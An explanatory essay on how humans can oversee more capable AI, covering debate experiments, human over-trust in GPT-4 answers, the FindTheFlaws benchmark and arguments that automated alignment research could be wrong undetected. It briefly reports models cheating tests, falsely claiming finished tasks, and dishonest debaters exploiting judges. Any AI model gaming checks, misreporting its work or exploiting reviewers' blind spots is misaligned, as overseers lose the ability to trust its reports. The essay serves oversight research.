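In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one. Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, and the judge was a program that saw only the six pixels the debaters chose. Later experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 used questions about a long story that the judge could not read but the debaters could quote.

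| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, 2018 | Programs | Program | 59% with random pixels | 89% |
| Michael, 2023 | People | People | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
| Khan, 2024 | AI models | People | 60% with no help | 88% |
| Khan, 2024 | AI models | Weaker AI models | 48% with no help | 76% |

These gains are large, but the story experiments gave debate two advantages it may not have elsewhere. The judges could rely on the quotations because software confirmed that they came from the story, and the debaters' main advantage over the judges was having read a text the judges hadn't. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, the judges did not consistently do better with debate than when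 they answered alone.

The adviser in Michael's comparison also argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would have been right only half the time. Real AI systems are usually right about questions like these, so always agreeing with them works much better. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, say they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading AI model that argued for its own answer.

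Debate has a further weakness when arguments are long. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knows it is wrong somewhere but can't say where. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new form of debate that avoids this problem under certain mathematical assumptions. Their result is theoretical and doesn't establish that people would judge such debates well.

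### When checking makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people could improve on an AI system's answers. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75 percent of the time on its own. Those who could chat with it freely were right 69 percent of the time. Those who also saw its arguments for both possible answers were right 73 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

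People had far more time in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For every question, the participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that most, but not all, of the answers were right. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

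Participants were no more accurate with the list (73 percent) than without it (74 percent), and they would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer. More worryingly, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Many took a lack of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and so concluded that the AI was correct.

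This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and overlook signs that it isn't. The participants' research had some value, since their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong. But experts thought only 39 percent of the suggested points would help a non-expert discover GPT-4's mistakes, so many people were checking points that were unlikely to reveal them.

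These participants were not specialists, and GPT-4 is now an old model. An experienced surgeon would presumably catch more of the surgical mistakes. The experiment is still a reason for caution about any review that starts with the AI system's answer. Two simple precautions are to have reviewers record their own opinion before they see that answer, and to include some answers that the organizers know to be wrong. If reviewers approve the wrong answers as often as the rest, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.

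Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model did better than the people or the model alone. On the study's exam questions, people were more often right after short conversations than after long ones, and most often right when they didn't consult the model at all. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This approach raises the combined score but doesn't catch the model's mistakes on questions that people can't answer themselves, where oversight matters most.

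### Finding the real flaw

A reviewer can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a pension plan would bankrupt the fund because it assumes people will die younger than they do, and a reviewer rejects it because of a mislabelled chart. The rejection counts as a success in a test that records only verdicts, but the reviewer will approve the plan once somebody fixes the chart.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on both parts of the task in *FindTheFlaws*. They collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and had experts mark the errors in the flawed ones. The models then had to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, describe the error. The table gives the best model's results on three sets, alongside those of human experts. The F1 score for the verdict accounts for both false acceptances and false rejections, and a perfect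 score is 1.

| Material | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Real flaw named, best model | Real flaw named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict on the code but wrong reasons | Not applicable | Not applicable | 40% | 26% |

The third row is closest to the pension example. Both models and experts often missed the errors in an argument when they had no reason to object to its conclusion. This is a problem for debate, because a debater who defends the right answer and wins by raising a false objection against the opponent still earns the reward.

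The human scores are only a rough guide to what experts can do. A single clinician supplied the medical results, and programmers often disagreed about what the main error was. An AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may have favoured descriptions written in its own style. But the gap between verdicts and explanations is large enough that a test of an oversight method should measure both.

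### From tasks with answers to tasks without

Nearly all the evidence in favour of these methods comes from questions with known answers. Suppose debate helps judges catch 80 percent of the errors in mathematical arguments. To expect similar results on pension plans, a government has to assume several things:

- The judges are about as good at recognizing errors in economics as they were in mathematics.
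- The AI system makes similar kinds of mistakes in both subjects.
- It still makes those kinds of mistakes after developers have trained it to satisfy the judges.
- The mistakes of the system, the judges and any AI assistants overlap no more than they did in the test.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that these assumptions are likely to fail in *alignment research*, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some AI developers hope to have AI systems do much of this research, which people would then rely on to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the research could be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone.

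The first concern is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. In an invented example, reviewers catch 95 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones. Before training, an AI system's reports contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and the reviewers catch about 87 of the 100. After training, the reports contain 5 obvious errors and 15 subtle ones, and the reviewers catch about 6 of the 20. Because they find far fewer errors, they conclude that the system has become far more reliable, but they still miss about 14. The share of errors they catch has dropped from 87 to 31 percent, and a test done before training wouldn't reveal this.

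AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI system doing research that tests whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals. It names the file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Unfamiliar mistakes are worrying when they are also hard to spot, but some are obvious. Amateur Go players can see that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger, and no radiologist would miss a tumour outline that includes the scalp.

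The third problem is that AI systems with the same training tend to make the same errors, so ten of their studies may be worth little more than one. Suppose ten studies all find that a new model is safe, and each would give this result 80 percent of the time for a safe model and 40 percent of the time for an unsafe one. If the studies are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the studies would be just as favourable to an unsafe model as to a safe one. With that risk included, the combined ratio is only about 5, and more studies based on the same theory could not raise it above 5.

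This also limits what people can gain from debate and similar methods, which divide a difficult judgment into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still call for judgment, such as how relevant an experiment is. Someone then has to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't handle answers that share errors. For example, an economist who has dealt with a dozen separate objections to a pension plan still has to decide how many of them depend on the same wage forecast.

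Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, so they can't estimate how common such errors would be. They do cite signs of trouble in existing models. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of attempts. People caught those cases, however, and the argument is about cases they would miss. The argument is also weaker in fields where later results safely correct earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research lacks this protection, because the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

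### Testing whether a method will carry over

Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to get better evidence. One is to use tasks that are hard for non-experts to judge but easy for experts. Non-experts try an oversight method, and the experts' answers show whether it worked. Another is to use completed research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data, so the AI system has to reach conclusions the researchers already know. A third is to have one team hide errors in research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help, which would show what kinds of error escape each type of review.

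To deal with shared errors, they suggest testing AI systems on forecasts of related events, where researchers can later check whether the systems combined the evidence correctly. They also suggest asking an AI system to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what that research found. People could check those studies more carefully, and researchers could measure how well another AI system predicts the original findings from them. Finally, they call for a better understanding of how skills a model learns on one task carry over to another.

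These tests would help reject methods that don't work. If debate doesn't help a student judge a plan that an experienced economist finds easy, there is little reason to expect it to help the economist judge a plan that nobody finds easy. A successful test is harder to interpret, because the gap between a student and an economist may be unlike the gap between an economist and a far more capable AI system. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well oversight would work in four simple games if the AI system were 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. The overseer would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate game, but only about 10 percent of the time in a game about finding hidden weaknesses in code. A government should therefore want to see, in several subjects, how quickly a method's success rate falls as the gap widens.

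### Acting on an answer that nobody can check

A government can also act on less evidence if it reduces the harm from a wrong answer. Suppose a pension plan is worth 10 billion dollars if sound and costs 40 billion if not. Adopting it is worthwhile on average only if the chance that it is sound is above 80 percent (40/50). If the government can reverse the plan after losing only 5 billion, the required chance falls to 33 percent (5/15). This assumes that the government would notice the failure in time and be willing to reverse the plan.

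Some parts of a plan can be much easier to reverse than others. Parliament can lower a contribution rate again next year, but if it lets people withdraw their savings, it can't make them put the money back. The government could adopt the contribution rate on weaker evidence and postpone the withdrawals until the case for them is much stronger. It should assess each clause separately and ask experts to look for effects that repealing the law wouldn't undo.

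Staged adoption limits the loss further because an early failure would affect far fewer people. The government could apply the new rules to people born in one year, then to those born in the next five, and expand only if the results meet a standard it set beforehand. The early results would be only surrogates for retirement incomes decades later, but they would show whether employers can follow the rules and whether many people opt out.

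Before each stage, the AI system and the economists who doubt it should both record their forecasts and the reasons for them, because almost any result can seem to fit a forty-page plan afterwards. For example, the system might give a 10 percent chance that more than a fifth of workers will opt out in the first year, while the economists give 50 percent. If more than a fifth do, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of the economists' forecast. A series of such results would show whose understanding of the pension system is better.
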